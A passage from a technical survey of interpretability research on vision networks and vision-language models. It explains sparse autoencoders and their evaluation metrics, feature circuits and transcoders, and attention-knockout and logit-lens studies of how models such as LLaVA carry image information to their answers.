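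These neurons would be hard to find with methods that name a unit after the images that activate it, because their role is not to represent image content. Jiang and colleagues used them to defend against typographic attacks. A text-recognition program located the misleading word in each photograph, and the researchers moved the outliers onto the patches containing it. The attacks' success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the word with a plain colour. This suggests that the information about the word did not just move to other tokens, since the attacks should then have continued to work.

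## Sparse dictionaries for units with several meanings

Unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle shared property as the explanation, because feature visualization separately produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that superposition, such as spreading a car feature over units that mainly detect dogs, saves units for more important tasks. But someone who studies those units one at a time will not find a car detector. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover such features from the activations of the whole layer.

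### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If an input contains only the second feature, at strength 0.8, the layer's activations are 0.8 · d₂. Their dot products with the three directions are −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. A ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving only the second feature, at the correct strength.

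If the first and second features are both present at 0.8, the dot products are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8. After the ReLU, only the right features remain, but at half their strength. More dimensions reduce this interference. A layer with n dimensions can have only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. An SAE learns them from a large sample of a layer's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z, and its decoder uses z to rebuild x:

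z = ReLU( E(x − b) )

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of weights and b is a vector, all of which the SAE learns. Each column of D is a direction, and together these columns form the dictionary. Each entry of z tells how much of one direction to add. Researchers call these entries features, although whether they match anything that the network itself uses is a separate question. Training minimizes

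L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the sum penalizes active features. Without the sum, the solution would be ambiguous. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so z = (0.3, 1.1, 0.3) gives exactly the same activations as z = (0, 0.8, 0). The penalty is 1.7λ for the first and 0.8λ for the second, so training favours the second. Researchers hope that the sparsest description is also one that people can understand, but the loss does not measure meaning.

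The penalty also makes activations too small. In the single-feature example, if λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the activation is 0.7 instead of 0.8. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest activations. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active features than others. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, in which the first part must give a rough reconstruction on its own.

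Researchers usually report the reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always guessing the average. R² is 1 minus this fraction. They also report how many features are active per token and how much the network's accuracy changes when x̂ replaces x. For example, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, tested a published SAE for a small CLIP model. About 2.8% of the SAE's features were active, and using its reconstructions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. These measures show how much information the SAE preserves, but not whether people can understand its features.

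### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 leave gaps in the angles they cover. Gorton trained SAEs on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. In layer 3b, the SAE covered only the branch containing the curve units. Gorton then tested its features on drawn curves, as the Circuits team had tested the units. Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to angles in the gaps.

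The layer may therefore contain extra curve detectors in superposition. But Fel, Jacobs and colleagues later described the angle in this layer as one continuous quantity. If they are right, a larger dictionary may simply divide that quantity into smaller sections.

Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles. The SAE broke it down mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger values of λ. In these, the feature for both curves became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger, which is consistent with that suspicion. The change also shows that the contents of a dictionary depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presented these cases as examples and did not measure how often SAE features are clearer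 than units.

### Dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared features with single coordinates more systematically. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of an ImageNet classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. They rated 640 visualizations per layer without knowing whether each showed a feature or a coordinate. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same kind of rating, and both groups found the features clearer in every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where some features represented things like vanishing points or the space between two objects. Residual stream coordinates are a weak baseline, however, because they have no special meaning.

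Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced an automatic measure, the monosemanticity score. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ is the feature's activation on image n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate image encoder. Suppose two koala photographs each have an activation of 1 and a truck photograph has an activation of 0.1. If the similarity is 0.9 between the two koala photographs and 0.1 between the truck photograph and each of them, the score is (0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 1.2 ≈ 0.77.

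In a large CLIP model, the best single coordinate in each layer scored 0.01. The best feature of a BatchTopK SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73 even with a dictionary no larger than the layer, so sparsity helps without extra features. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00. But a larger dictionary is more likely to contain one very high score by chance, and a feature that is active on only a few nearly identical photographs could also score 1.00.

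The score matches human judgement fairly well. In 1,000 questions, 71 people compared the top images of two units and chose the more focused set. The majority choice matched the score in 79.0% of questions. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score, like the automated one that Zimmermann and colleagues applied to 70 million units, measures whether images look alike, not what the feature does in the network.

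Steering tests whether changing a feature changes the model's output. Pach and colleagues placed an SAE after LLaVA's image encoder, set one feature to a chosen value on every image token and passed the decoded vectors to the language model. This could insert a concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it. However, ordinary images may never produce the chosen value.

### Different runs and retrained models

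SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can end up with different dictionaries. A feature that appears in only one of them may reflect that training run more than the network. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares SAEs from different runs to see whether they break down the same input in the same way, and whether their individual features respond selectively to the same things. It also measures how well the features identify categories in six image collections. Similar scores on this measure would not show that two dictionaries match, because different features can identify the categories equally well.

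A dictionary can also stop working when the network changes. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings and then fine-tuned CLIP on a classification task. The fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.22 to 1.28, which means the old dictionary reconstructed the new embeddings less accurately than their mean would. Only 19% of the original features were preserved. When the researchers penalized changes in the embeddings, the unexplained fraction stayed at 0.23, but feature overlap was still only 67%.

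They propose including the SAE in the further training. The loss penalizes changes that the dictionary cannot describe, and features that activate on an image where they were previously inactive. They report that the resulting models match or exceed the best existing methods on ImageNet and altered versions of it. This keeps the dictionary useful, but only for models trained to fit it.

### CLIP models trained to be sparse

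Qin and colleagues made CLIP's own embeddings sparse instead of training a separate dictionary. They trained CLIP from scratch with a ReLU after its final projection and lengthened its embeddings from 768 numbers to 55,296. On average, only 0.66% of the numbers were nonzero, even without a sparsity penalty. In smaller experiments, the ReLU alone lowered accuracy, while longer embeddings without the ReLU had no zeros. Limiting the factor eᵗ in CLIP's loss made the embeddings even sparser.

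The sparse model averaged 75.6% accuracy on six general classification tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data. It did slightly worse on ImageNet, with 77.1% against 78.0%. It was also worse at finding the right photograph for a caption, with 43.7% against 45.5%. The researchers suspected that it concentrates on the main subject of an image, whereas captions often mention several. The longer embeddings add 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which may explain any improvement.

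Qin and colleagues compared the model with SAEs by measuring the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, an even sparser version of their model scored 0.559, and two published CLIP SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521. The SAEs were only slightly above the dataset's baseline of 0.485. The comparison is not controlled, because at least one of the SAEs was for a much smaller CLIP model.

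Most of the sparse model's features responded to both images and text, so the researchers could name a feature by finding the words that activated it most. One feature responded to "goatee" early in training, then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham. In an earlier study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, most features of SAEs trained on ordinary CLIP embeddings responded to only images or only text. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings from sparse models don't directly transfer to ordinary ones.

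They also built a vision-language model on the sparse encoder and, for 50,000 photographs, tried to make it name a random class instead of the right one. Changing more features, or changing them more strongly, moved the answers further towards the new class but also produced more abnormally long, broken answers. They settled on changing only one or two features.

### Patches that activate a feature without causing it

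People usually name a feature after the images or patches on which it is most active. In a ViT, this can be misleading because attention may have brought the relevant information from another part of the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP feature labelled "Despair". In one image, it was most active on a patch of background floor, but the main cause was spilled pills elsewhere. According to the paper, the feature responds only when such pills appear together with a frowning face.

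They found the cause with an attribution method that traces a feature's activation back through the SAE and the ViT to the image patches. To test the method, they started with a blank image and added patches in order of their attribution. This restored the feature's activation much better than adding the patches where the feature was most active. Mostly blank images are unnatural inputs, but equally so for both methods.

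Han and colleagues also checked the first 100 features of each layer for cases where the active patches and the causes were in different places. They found few before layer 9, all of them features of the class token. The share of such cases peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They admit that judging this by eye is subjective, but the result suggests that top patches are a reasonable guide to most features and misleading for a substantial minority in the later layers.

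### Random dictionaries and labelled concepts

Researchers can also test a dictionary by comparing its features with concepts that people have labelled in the images. A large dictionary will match some labels by chance, so Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, subtracted the score of an SAE with random weights.

They matched each concept with a small group of features, because an SAE may divide one concept among several. The measure of agreement is the F₁ score:

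F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of images where the concept is present and the features are active, FP the number where only the features are active, and FN the number where only the concept is present. Suppose ten images show a bird with a striped belly. A feature that is active on six of them and no others scores 12/16 = 0.75. Adding a second feature, active on the other four and on one image without such a bird, raises the score to 20/21 ≈ 0.95. The method keeps adding features until the score stops rising.

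A feature could match "striped belly" because it responds to something that usually accompanies stripes, such as a particular background. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute, for example a solid belly and a striped one. They checked whether the matched features turned on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. Of the measures they evaluated, only this test and their matching score reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

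For SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but could respond less accurately to the edited images, so Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This conflicts with the monosemanticity scores, which were highest for the largest dictionaries. The edited images are better evidence here, because a very narrow feature can have nearly identical top images and still fail to respond when its supposed concept appears in other images. However, the test misses features that represent something nobody labelled.

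### A test of the linear representation hypothesis

SAEs depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents human-understandable concepts as directions and adds those directions together. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the usual measures can show that an SAE has found such directions. A dictionary's many directions can be nearly perpendicular, with only a few active at a time, and still mean nothing to a person.

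They adapted a test from research on language models. They divided each image into a four-by-four grid, and a VLM described every square. For each feature, a language model proposed a concept based on the descriptions and activations for five strongly activating images. It then used the concept to predict the feature's activations on the squares of five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The feature's autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

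The researchers tested three types of SAE on three image encoders and three image collections, for a total of 27 combinations. R² was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the average autointerpretability score was only between 0.02 and 0.43. For instance, a TopK SAE trained on bird photographs had an R² of 0.95 and a score of 0.02. The autointerpretability and monosemanticity scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any of the other measures. Sparser SAEs tended to have dictionary directions further from perpendicular, the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis.

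Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score with a survey about two features, which people identified as "branches" and "water". Across images, the language model's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). When they shuffled the descriptions, the average score fell to about zero, so the descriptions carry information. They also note that a low score may come from a poor description of a square rather than an unclear feature.

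The SAEs raise further doubts. About half of all features were active at once in the standard SAEs and about a fifth in the TopK SAEs, so neither type was very sparse. In the standard SAEs, a measure of similarity among the dictionary directions was identical to four decimal places for all three image collections. That would be surprising if training had changed the directions much, so they may have stayed close to their random starting values. The 27 combinations also fall into three groups by SAE type, so a correlation between two measures may mostly reflect differences between the types.

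The monosemanticity scores, all below 0.11, are hard to compare with the earlier ones because Chiaburu and colleagues trained their SAEs on patches, while Pach and colleagues had mostly used the class token. The formula Pach and colleagues printed is also a problem, because it divides by the number of image pairs instead of their total weight. A feature active on 1% of images could then score at most about 0.0001, which is incompatible with their published scores near 1. If Chiaburu and colleagues followed the printed formula, their sparse features would have scored very low however clear they were.

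The results are good evidence that accurate reconstruction does not make a dictionary understandable. They do not refute the hypothesis, because a network could represent concepts as directions that these SAEs failed to find.

### Circuits made from dictionary features

The original aim of the Circuits project was to explain how features produce other features. The residual replacement model attempts this for ViTs. It replaces the residual stream at each layer with SAE features, averaged over all tokens, and a term for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. It then estimates how much a feature u affects the score m of a class through a feature d in the next layer:

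I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here u′ is the feature's median activation. Suppose raising d by 1 raises the score by 2, raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5, and u is 3 above its median. The estimated effect is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The method selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that most affect them, and so on back to the first layer.

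For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes in layer 6 and round fruit in layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9. A circuit for a curve feature combined colour contrasts into lines and lines into curves, much as InceptionV1 does.

To test a circuit C, the researchers set everything outside it to its median and measured the class score. Faithfulness compares this with the score of the full model G and the score when no features are left:

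faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(G) − m(∅) )

If the three scores are 8 for the circuit, 10 for the full model and 2 for no features, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. The researchers averaged this over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet photographs:

| Circuit | ImageNet ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, chosen by the method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| SAE features, chosen at random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
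| Single coordinates, chosen by the method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

A correction for noisy gradients accounts for much of this. Without it, the feature circuits for the ImageNet ViT reached 74.2%.

A circuit can produce the right score without having the right connections. The researchers therefore removed its features from one layer and measured how much its features in later layers declined. The average decline was about 54% in all three models, compared with 31 to 36% for random circuits. This gap is much smaller than the gap in faithfulness, so the evidence is weaker for the individual connections than for the set of features.

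The circuits still helped find a mistake. Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars show graffiti, and the circuit for that class included a graffiti feature. The researchers removed such misleading features for seven classes, finding each from a single image. The model's ability to tell the real object from an image with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

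Transcoders use sparse features in another way. Instead of rebuilding a layer's activations, a transcoder receives the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so it can take the MLP's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of every layer up to j contribute to the predicted output of the MLP in layer j:

ŷⱼ = W₁ⱼz₁ + W₂ⱼz₂ + … + Wⱼⱼzⱼ

Here zᵢ contains the sparse features of layer i, and Wᵢⱼ contains the weights from those features to layer j. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders for two 12-layer CLIP models. In most settings, the transcoders explained 89 to 95% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs.

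On the smaller ImageNet test set, which has 100 classes, the CLIP model with larger patches had an accuracy of 80.4%. Replacing its last five MLPs with TopK transcoders left accuracy unchanged, but replacing all 12 lowered it to 68.9%, because each layer then received the errors of the layers before it. The model with smaller patches lost less accuracy, falling from 84.3% to 80.9%.

When the researchers replaced the MLPs' outputs only for the class token, accuracy stayed at about 80.9%, even with all 12 MLPs replaced. This is a lenient test, because Gandelsman and colleagues had already found that CLIP loses little accuracy when averages replace the MLPs' direct contributions to the class token.

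Chatzoudis and colleagues then used the sum to measure how much each earlier layer contributes to the last MLP's output. On the same 100 classes, removing the highest-scoring layer lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four highest-scoring layers did not change accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, keeping only the top four layers gave 60.0% accuracy, hardly better than the 59.7% after removing the top layer. These scores describe whole layers, so they do not yet identify a circuit of individual features.

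Neither method explains attention directly. The residual replacement model includes attention's effects only through gradients and averages over token positions, while the transcoders leave the attention heads unchanged.

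## How a language model reads an image

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a cat on a bed and asks, "What is on the bed?" The image encoder and the connector turn the photograph into 576 visual tokens, one for each patch, and the language model receives these tokens, followed by the question. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the final position in the sequence, after the last layer. Information about the cat therefore has to travel from a few visual tokens to that position. Researchers have traced this route by removing tokens, blocking attention and decoding activations.

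In the language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the image comes before the question. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that the activations at the visual tokens therefore depend only on the image. They are the same whether the question is about the cat, the bed or the curtains. If the model selects the parts of the image that matter for a question, it must do so at the question and answer positions.

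### Removing the tokens where an object lies

The visual tokens at the cat's location may not contain the information that it is a cat. The encoder's attention layers have already mixed information between patches, and Darcet and colleagues found background tokens that hold information about the whole image. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested where LLaVA-1.5 gets its information about small objects in COCO photographs. They kept a photograph only if the model identified the object in the original but not when noise covered the object. This excluded objects that the model could guess from the rest of the scene.

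The researchers replaced selected visual tokens with an average token calculated from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They asked the model to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong. The token counts are averages for the first two tasks.

| Tokens replaced | Number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
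|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest attribution scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the information is therefore near the object, but the tokens on the object do not contain all of it. The headline drop of over 70% came from removing the adjacent tokens as well as those on the object. Removing the tokens with unusually long vectors, which correspond to Darcet's outliers, made little difference. Results were similar for LLaVA-Phi, which uses a different language model.

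### Reading visual tokens as words

Visual tokens do not correspond to words when they leave the connector. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to them at every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and found that they became easier to read in later layers. In 170 photographs with larger objects, an average of 23.7% of the tokens on an object decoded to its name at the best layer for each photograph, which was layer 25.7 of 33 on average. In a small Qwen2-VL model, the average was 6.5%, and the best layer was 25.1 of 29 on average. Using the same layer for every photograph would give lower percentages. Some tokens that did not decode to the object's name decoded to a detail instead, such as "diam", probably the start of "diamond", on a patterned sweater.

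This result was unexpected because LLaVA is not trained to predict words at the positions of visual tokens. Neo and colleagues suggest that the language model's layers move activations towards words anyway, as they do for text.

Other work also shows a change in the middle layers. In one LLaVA example in *Encoded but Unused*, image tokens covering a plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards. The ICLR Blogposts review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* describes a study of LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP by Huo and colleagues, in which the decoded probabilities were spread over many words in the early layers and much more concentrated in the middle ones.

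Two papers from 2026 suggest that the logit lens misses some of what visual tokens contain. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that visual tokens in layers 26 to 28 often decoded to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component that the activations shared with text in general, the same tokens decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

*LatentLens* (2026) compares a visual token with the activations of words in phrases, whereas the logit lens compares it with the output layer's single direction for each word. For one token at layer 0, the closest phrases described swirling grass, white swirls on a plane's tail and a frizzy cat's tail, while the logit lens gave "cir", "faucet" and "rawn". The paper reports that the phrases were more interpretable across 20 randomly sampled examples, including some from early layers. If so, visual tokens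 at early layers may already contain recognizable information that the output layer cannot decode.

Neo and colleagues also found readable content that had no visible effect on the output. Background tokens sometimes decoded to numbers that seemed to count the objects in the image. Removing those tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens afterwards.

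### Blocking attention between image and question

Attention knockout stops information from moving between chosen pairs of positions in chosen layers. The attention weights are

A = softmax( QKᵀ/√d + M )

where QKᵀ/√d contains a score for each pair of positions, and M is normally 0 where attention is allowed and −∞ where it is not. Setting another entry of M to −∞ makes that weight zero. For example, if a question token gives three earlier tokens equal scores, each has a weight of 1/3. Blocking one raises the other two to 1/2, so the experiment also strengthens the remaining connections.

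In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used this method on the 40-layer version of LLaVA-1.5. They chose six types of question that the model answered correctly, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" They blocked nine consecutive layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer. A fall from 0.8 to 0.32, for example, is a change of −60%.

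Blocking attention from the question to the image lowered the probability in two separate ranges of layers. In the first few layers, the drop averaged about 60%. Around layer 10, it was about 21% for four types of question and smaller for the other two. Blocking only the patches without the objects in question caused most of the first drop, while blocking only the patches with those objects caused most of the second. For the photograph of the cat, this suggests that the question tokens first receive general information about the room, then information about the bed and what is on it.

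In the middle layers, the information moves from the question to the last position. Blocking attention from the last position to the question lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 30%, while blocking its direct attention to the image had almost no effect for most questions. The logit lens at the last position showed the answer in lower case by the middle layers, with a probability of 20 to 70%, and the capitalized word replaced it in later layers. Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern in three other LLaVA models.

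Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied longer answers from InternVL2-76B, a much larger model. They gave it 80 photographs with the instruction "describe the image", then compared the objects it mentioned with and without the knockout. A second language model matched the objects and calculated an F₁ score. Differences in how the second model identified objects limited the score to about 0.8 even when the knockout had little effect.

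When the generated words could not attend to the image in any layer, the score was still 0.4. The instruction's words contain no information about the photograph, so their activations must have acquired it from the visual tokens. When the instruction could not attend to the image but the generated words could, the score was 0. This shows that the model normally depends on the instruction tokens, but it may also have failed because it had never processed an instruction whose activations lacked image information.

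Kaduri and colleagues also used the internal activations to compress the context to one-twentieth of its size. With the compressed context, the model kept 96% of its performance on visual questions, so the compressed information is useful for more than rough descriptions.

### Where the accounts disagree

These experiments show that question tokens collect information from the image, but in different layers. Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect in the first few layers. Kaduri and colleagues found that early layers contribute little, and that access to the image in only the middle layers, about a quarter of the total, is nearly enough. The difference may come from the models or the tasks, since one study used short answers and the other used descriptions.

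Another dispute concerns whether a small group of visual tokens summarizes the image. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied questions that require outside knowledge. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they might ask, "Which city is this building located in?" In a second run, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which makes the answer "Seattle" unlikely. They then copied activations from the first run into the second and calculated

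effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

for the probability of "Seattle". If copying one layer's activation raised this probability from 0.05 to 0.6, the effect would be 0.55. Adding noise to the visual tokens, the usual way to corrupt such a run, had not worked, because with 576 noisy tokens it was difficult to restore the answer.

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects, while in its text-only counterpart the important MLPs were in layers 4 to 7. Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA retrieves facts from earlier layers when it answers questions about images. However, the two runs between which activations were copied used the same image but different wording, so a copied activation may restore the reference to the photograph rather than a stored fact about the building.

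Basu and colleagues also changed the weights of a single early MLP to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. The result shows that early layers can control the answer. It is weaker evidence that those layers store the facts, because an edit can add information that a layer did not already contain.

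In the first attention layer, the words "this building" attended most strongly to the last 36 or so of the 576 visual tokens. Basu and colleagues suggested that these tokens might summarize the image. Neo and colleagues tested this idea by blocking attention from all the other visual tokens to the last row of the image. The model's accuracy did not change, whichever range of layers they blocked.

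The test does not completely rule out a summary. The last row has only 24 tokens, so about 12 of Basu's tokens could still gather information. The image encoder could also have written a summary into the last tokens before the language model received them. But the model usually missed a small object when its tokens and their neighbours were removed, even though the last tokens usually remained, so any summary in them was not enough to identify the object. Such a summary might be enough to identify a famous building that fills the photograph.

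The experiments also differ on whether the last position takes information directly from the image. Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the object's tokens and the adjacent ones. The model kept 82% of its original performance on 100 open questions when they did this in layers 15 to 24, and 67% when they did it in all layers. So the model does use this direct route, but it can often answer without it, probably because the question tokens also contain the information.

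Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct effect except for questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" Many of their other questions offered a choice of answers, such as "wood or metal", so the model only had to select a word from the question, whereas for the cat on the bed it has to supply the word itself. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because "What is common to the bike and the dog?" offers no choice, and questions of that type showed no clear direct effect.

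### The same task in text and in images

VLMs often do worse on a task with an image than on the same task in text. For example, they count the words in a list more accurately than the objects in a picture. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3 (7 to 12 billion parameters) use for the image and text versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, the order of objects in a scene, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. For counting, the model received either a list of objects or a picture of them, followed by a question such as "How many bananas are there?"

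The researchers estimated how much each attention head and MLP neuron contributed to the right answer at each position. They added the highest-scoring components to a circuit until its faithfulness exceeded 80%. To measure faithfulness, they gave all other components activations from a prompt with a different answer. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which have more tokens to cover.

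They divided each circuit into three parts: the data (the list or picture), the query (the question about it) and the last position. They measured the overlap of two sets of components with the IoU and corrected it for chance:

corrected overlap = (IoU − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the IoU of random sets of the same sizes. If the IoU is 0.28 and r is 0.10, the corrected overlap is 0.18/0.90 = 0.20.

The overlap was close to zero for the data, 12% for the query and 38% for the last position. The low overlap for the query is surprising because the question is the same text in both versions. It was also low in Gemma 3, whose language model learned from images and text together from the start.

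Different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between the image and text circuits, in both directions, and measured faithfulness again. Swapping the query or last-position components made little difference, but swapping the data components reduced faithfulness as much as using random ones.

The query components that matter most for text can also process a question about an image, even though most of them were not in the image circuit. The overlap is therefore probably low because the model contains several sets of components that can process the question, and the procedure picked different ones for images and text. Only the processing of the data itself appears to be specific to images or text.

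The visual tokens became more similar to the tokens of the matching text in later layers, but by then much of their information had already moved to the question's tokens. Nikankin and colleagues thought this might explain the difference in accuracy, so they tried back-patching. They recorded the visual tokens' activations in a layer from the second half of the model, then ran the model again with these activations inserted into a layer from the first half, so that their information could reach the question's tokens.

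Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gains varied widely. Accuracy on the mood of a scene rose by 17.8 points in Pixtral and 2.1 in Qwen2-VL, while accuracy on facts about people and landmarks rose by only 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL.

The average is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best. A model with 28 layers has 195 such pairs, and they tested up to three window sizes for each. Part of the gain could also come from the extra computation. As a control, they back-patched the text prompts, and the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, although accuracy on text was already higher, so it had less room to improve.

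### Whether images and text share features

A feature for cats might respond both to the word "cat" and to the visual tokens of a cat. This shows that the two inputs produce similar activations. Showing that the model uses the feature in both cases requires further evidence that the feature affects the model's answer in each.

Some of the evidence comes from a language model trained only on text. Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) attached an image encoder to such a model through a learned linear map, without changing the language model's weights. As Neo and colleagues note, Schwettmann's team found neurons that correspond to visual concepts, responding to parts of an image and promoting related words. Removing these neurons changed the model's captions, so they play a causal role in captioning. Training on text had therefore produced neurons that the model could also use for images. However,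 a neuron that promotes the word "horse" may be a general route to that word rather than a detector of horses in both text and images.

Anthropic (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that accepts both text and images. The activations came only from text, but some of the resulting features also responded to images. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Artificially increasing this feature's activation made the model write about the bridge, but that experiment does not show that the model relies on the feature when someone asks about a photograph.

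In 2025, Anthropic studied drawings made from text characters or SVG code, which describes shapes as text. Some features for parts of a face, such as eyes, responded to those parts in both kinds of drawing and in ordinary prose. Changing features while the model produced a drawing could change what it drew. The drawings reach the model as text, without passing through an image encoder, so these results are evidence that one feature can respond to very different written forms, but not that it responds to photographs.

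*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared how LLaVA-1.5 represents images and text. For each of several ImageNet classes, it identified the 1% of SAE features that responded most to images and the 1% that responded most to text. The two groups overlapped for most classes. The paper calls this analysis preliminary and qualitative, and the overlap is evidence only of similarity.

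Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed the broader semantic hub hypothesis, which holds that a language model's middle layers represent inputs with the same meaning in similar ways, whether they are English, another language, code, images or sound. The name comes from a theory that a central hub in the human brain connects regions specialized for each sense. Logit lens results like Neo's support the claim that the representations are similar. Wu and colleagues also used one kind of input to change activations in the shared space and found predictable effects on outputs for another, which is evidence that the model uses the space for both.

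*Same Task, Different Circuits* found that the circuits for images and text had few components in common. This can still be consistent with the hub hypothesis, because a hub is a shared representation in the activations, and different heads and neurons can read from and write to the same direction. Exchanging parts of the two circuits worked at the query and last positions, which fits a shared representation there. The exchange failed at the data positions, and visual tokens align slowly, which suggests that images join the shared representation late.

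### Comparing a VLM with its base model

Another approach is to compare a VLM with the language model it was built from. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this for LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They took SAEs trained on the original language models and continued training them on the VLMs' activations for 50,000 questions about images. Because each feature started from a known direction, they could measure how far that direction had turned. They mainly used SAEs trained on the text tokens. In SAEs trained on visual tokens, the features turned much further in the early layers, where the connector's output still differs from ordinary text activations.

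The researchers looked for features that were active on images and were in the 25% whose directions had turned most. These made up about 5% of all features in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B. The cutoff always selects the most-changed quarter, even if all the changes are small, so the percentages do not measure how much learning from images changed each model.

They then searched this group for features that were more active in a particular task, such as reading text in images or judging where objects are, and tested them by removal. If v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and y is an activation, they replaced y with

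y − (y · v)v

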